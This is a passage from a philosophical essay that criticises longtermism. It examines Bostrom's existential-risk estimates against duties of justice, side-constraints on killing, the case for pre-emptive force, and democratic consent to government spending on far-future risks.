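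If favouring our contemporaries means multiplying their interests by some number, it runs into the same problem as the prerogative. The number would have to be absurdly large for their interests to outweigh those of all the people who, on Bostrom's estimates, are still to come.

Duties of justice are harder to outweigh because they don't work like multipliers. If a factory has poisoned a town's water, its owners must compensate the town, even if the money would do more good in an asteroid survey. A country that has promised aid or taken another people's land has a similar duty. Perhaps those who owe the money could delay payment if it were certain to save the world, but a very small chance of doing so doesn't justify leaving the debt unpaid.

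This limits the money available for the far future without making the far future unimportant. The factory's owners may have a great deal left once they have paid what they owe, but the second premise of the stakes argument, that no serious side-constraints apply, is true only of the money that remains. How much remains depends on what the rich owe to the poor. People who think that global poverty is largely the result of injustice will conclude that much of what donors call charity is really repayment, and that donors are not free to redirect it.

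### Killing for a small cut in risk

Bostrom's arithmetic appears to justify much worse acts than leaving debts unpaid. If a cut of $10^{-8}$ in existential risk is worth a hundred million lives, then killing a million people to achieve it produces an expected gain of 99 million lives. Yet almost everyone would call the killing monstrous, and there would be a 99,999,999 in 100,000,000 chance that the million people had been murdered for nothing.

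Some critics fear that people will draw such conclusions. Émile Torres has warned that belief in an astronomically valuable future could lead people to excuse atrocities. Peter Singer, although a utilitarian, warned in 2021 that if we see everything in terms of human extinction, today's problems may seem trivial and almost anything that helps us survive may seem justified.

The most quoted evidence for this worry is Bostrom's remark that even the worst wars and plagues are "mere ripples" when we consider humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that he sets the threshold for an existential risk so high that genocide does not qualify, and that this comes close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples. The chapter also objects to a graph of world population in his 2013 article on which, according to the caption, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register".

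Bostrom was comparing the size of events, and he wrote in the same paper that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. Still, his comparison is factually questionable. He says that past disasters have not determined the long-term fate of our species, but he also calls the first atomic bomb test the first human-made existential risk, and that test was a product of the Second World War. If the war led to the weapons that may yet end civilisation, it mattered far more to our long-term fate than he allows.

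Defenders of longtermism have two main answers to the charge that they would permit atrocities, one of which relies on side-constraints. Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism would not justify the guillotine, even if the French Revolution helped to make the world more liberal and democratic. They hold that constraints against such serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so. They add that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good, and that France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

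It matters a great deal whether these constraints are absolute or can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. Many people believe that killing an innocent person is wrong even to save five others, but might be right to save enough people. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives saved for each person killed. Killing a million people would then have to save a billion. On Bostrom's conservative figures, the cut in risk saves only a tenth of that in expectation, but on his larger estimates it easily saves enough. So a constraint with a threshold would still forbid the killing on those larger estimates only if expected lives don't count towards the threshold in the ordinary way. For example, we might say that killing could be justified only if it were very likely to prevent a far greater number of deaths.

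The other answer is that anyone who reaches such a conclusion should distrust her own calculations. Nobody can measure a change in risk as small as $10^{-8}$, and mass murder could itself increase the risk. If there is even a one in a million chance that the killings will start a war that ends civilisation, they raise existential risk by a hundred times as much as they were meant to reduce it. People also have a strong tendency to believe what suits them. Bostrom himself has warned about "speculative risk-mongering", and rulers who want to use violence have often exaggerated threats to justify it.

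This second answer is sensible, but it makes the wrongness of the killings depend on a mistake in the forecast. If the figures were certain, the objection would disappear, though most people would still condemn the killers. The answer also raises a question about consistency. If we do not trust a $10^{-8}$ estimate when it would justify murder, why should we trust it when it would justify funding a laboratory instead of saving a million people from malaria? We can reply that killing is worse than failing to save. But side-constraints cover only the killing, so someone who respected all of them could still let a million people die because of a number she cannot check. To object to that, we have to rely on limits to aggregation, duties to the living, or doubts about the estimate itself.

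Bostrom thinks that some constraints can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. In the 2002 paper he imagines that one laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost any object atom by atom, and that others will soon use such machines to make self-replicating robots that destroy all life. Most countries agree to controls, but a few refuse. He argues that if persuasion and pressure fail, a powerful state or coalition may use force against those countries, even before they have attacked anyone. He adds that the force should be no greater than necessary, and that it may be right to compensate the targeted country's people.

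This is very different from killing a million people to cut existential risk by $10^{-8}$, because the disaster is highly likely, the force is aimed at those who are creating the danger, and no peaceful option remains. Many people who believe in side-constraints would allow it as a kind of self-defence. The practical worry is that leaders may wrongly think they are in this situation. More than twenty years after Bostrom described the machine, nobody has built it, so a government that had attacked its rivals over nanotechnology in 2005 would have started a war over a threat that was not imminent.

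### Governments and citizens who disagree

Governments make most decisions about war, refuges and dangerous research. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. Institutions have far more power. For example, the United States federal government alone planned to spend about \$6 trillion in 2022. Institutions also affect how well a society handles many kinds of danger, and they can last a long time, as the American constitution has. Greaves and MacAskill add that many people expect public officials to think more than private individuals about overall consequences.

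Governments, however, spend other people's money and can punish those who refuse to pay. A philanthropist can fund a refuge for the survivors of a catastrophe without anyone's agreement, but a finance minister who funds one with tax revenue takes money from citizens who might have preferred a hospital and who may see no value in bringing future people into existence. Even if those citizens are mistaken about population ethics, it isn't obvious that she is entitled to overrule them.

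Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that it is undemocratic to base the study of risks to all humanity on the beliefs of a small, powerful and unrepresentative group. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes the longtermist movement as small, well funded and "stealthily influential". Because these criticisms concern who makes the decisions, they would matter even if every longtermist argument were sound.

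A longtermist can reply that democracies already exclude the people with the most at stake, since nobody born after 2100 can vote today. Children cannot vote either, and we do not think a majority may therefore ignore their interests. This is a good argument for protecting people who will exist whatever we do, or whose lives we might make miserable. It is weaker when we are deciding whether there will be any future people, since on many views never existing is not an injustice to anyone.

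Some policies avoid the conflict. Officials can defend pandemic monitoring to citizens who care only about their own families, and by Shulman and Thornley's figures, this kind of justification already supports much more spending than governments now undertake. The minister could try to persuade citizens to pay for a pure refuge programme, as Shulman and Thornley suggest. She could also support an office to represent future generations in parliament, provided that voters can abolish it. It would be wrong for her to hide the refuge's cost in the health budget because she expected to lose the argument.

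Bostrom wanted people to discuss the case for pre-emptive force well in advance, because democracies find it difficult to act decisively without some public support. That is a practical reason for seeking consent, and a democrat would add the moral reason that citizens are entitled to a say in the risks their government takes on their behalf. In an emergency, such as an invasion, a government may have to act first and explain itself later. But most spending on existential risk goes through budgets, treaties and research programmes that take years to set up, which leaves time to ask the people who will pay.

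Schmidt and Barrett think the conflicts between longtermism and values such as legitimacy and democracy are less clear-cut than they seem. One reason may be that each generation's institutions shape the next generation's choices. A government that forced an unpopular programme on its citizens for the sake of the far future would weaken the habit of accountable rule, which later generations may need in order to correct that government's mistakes.
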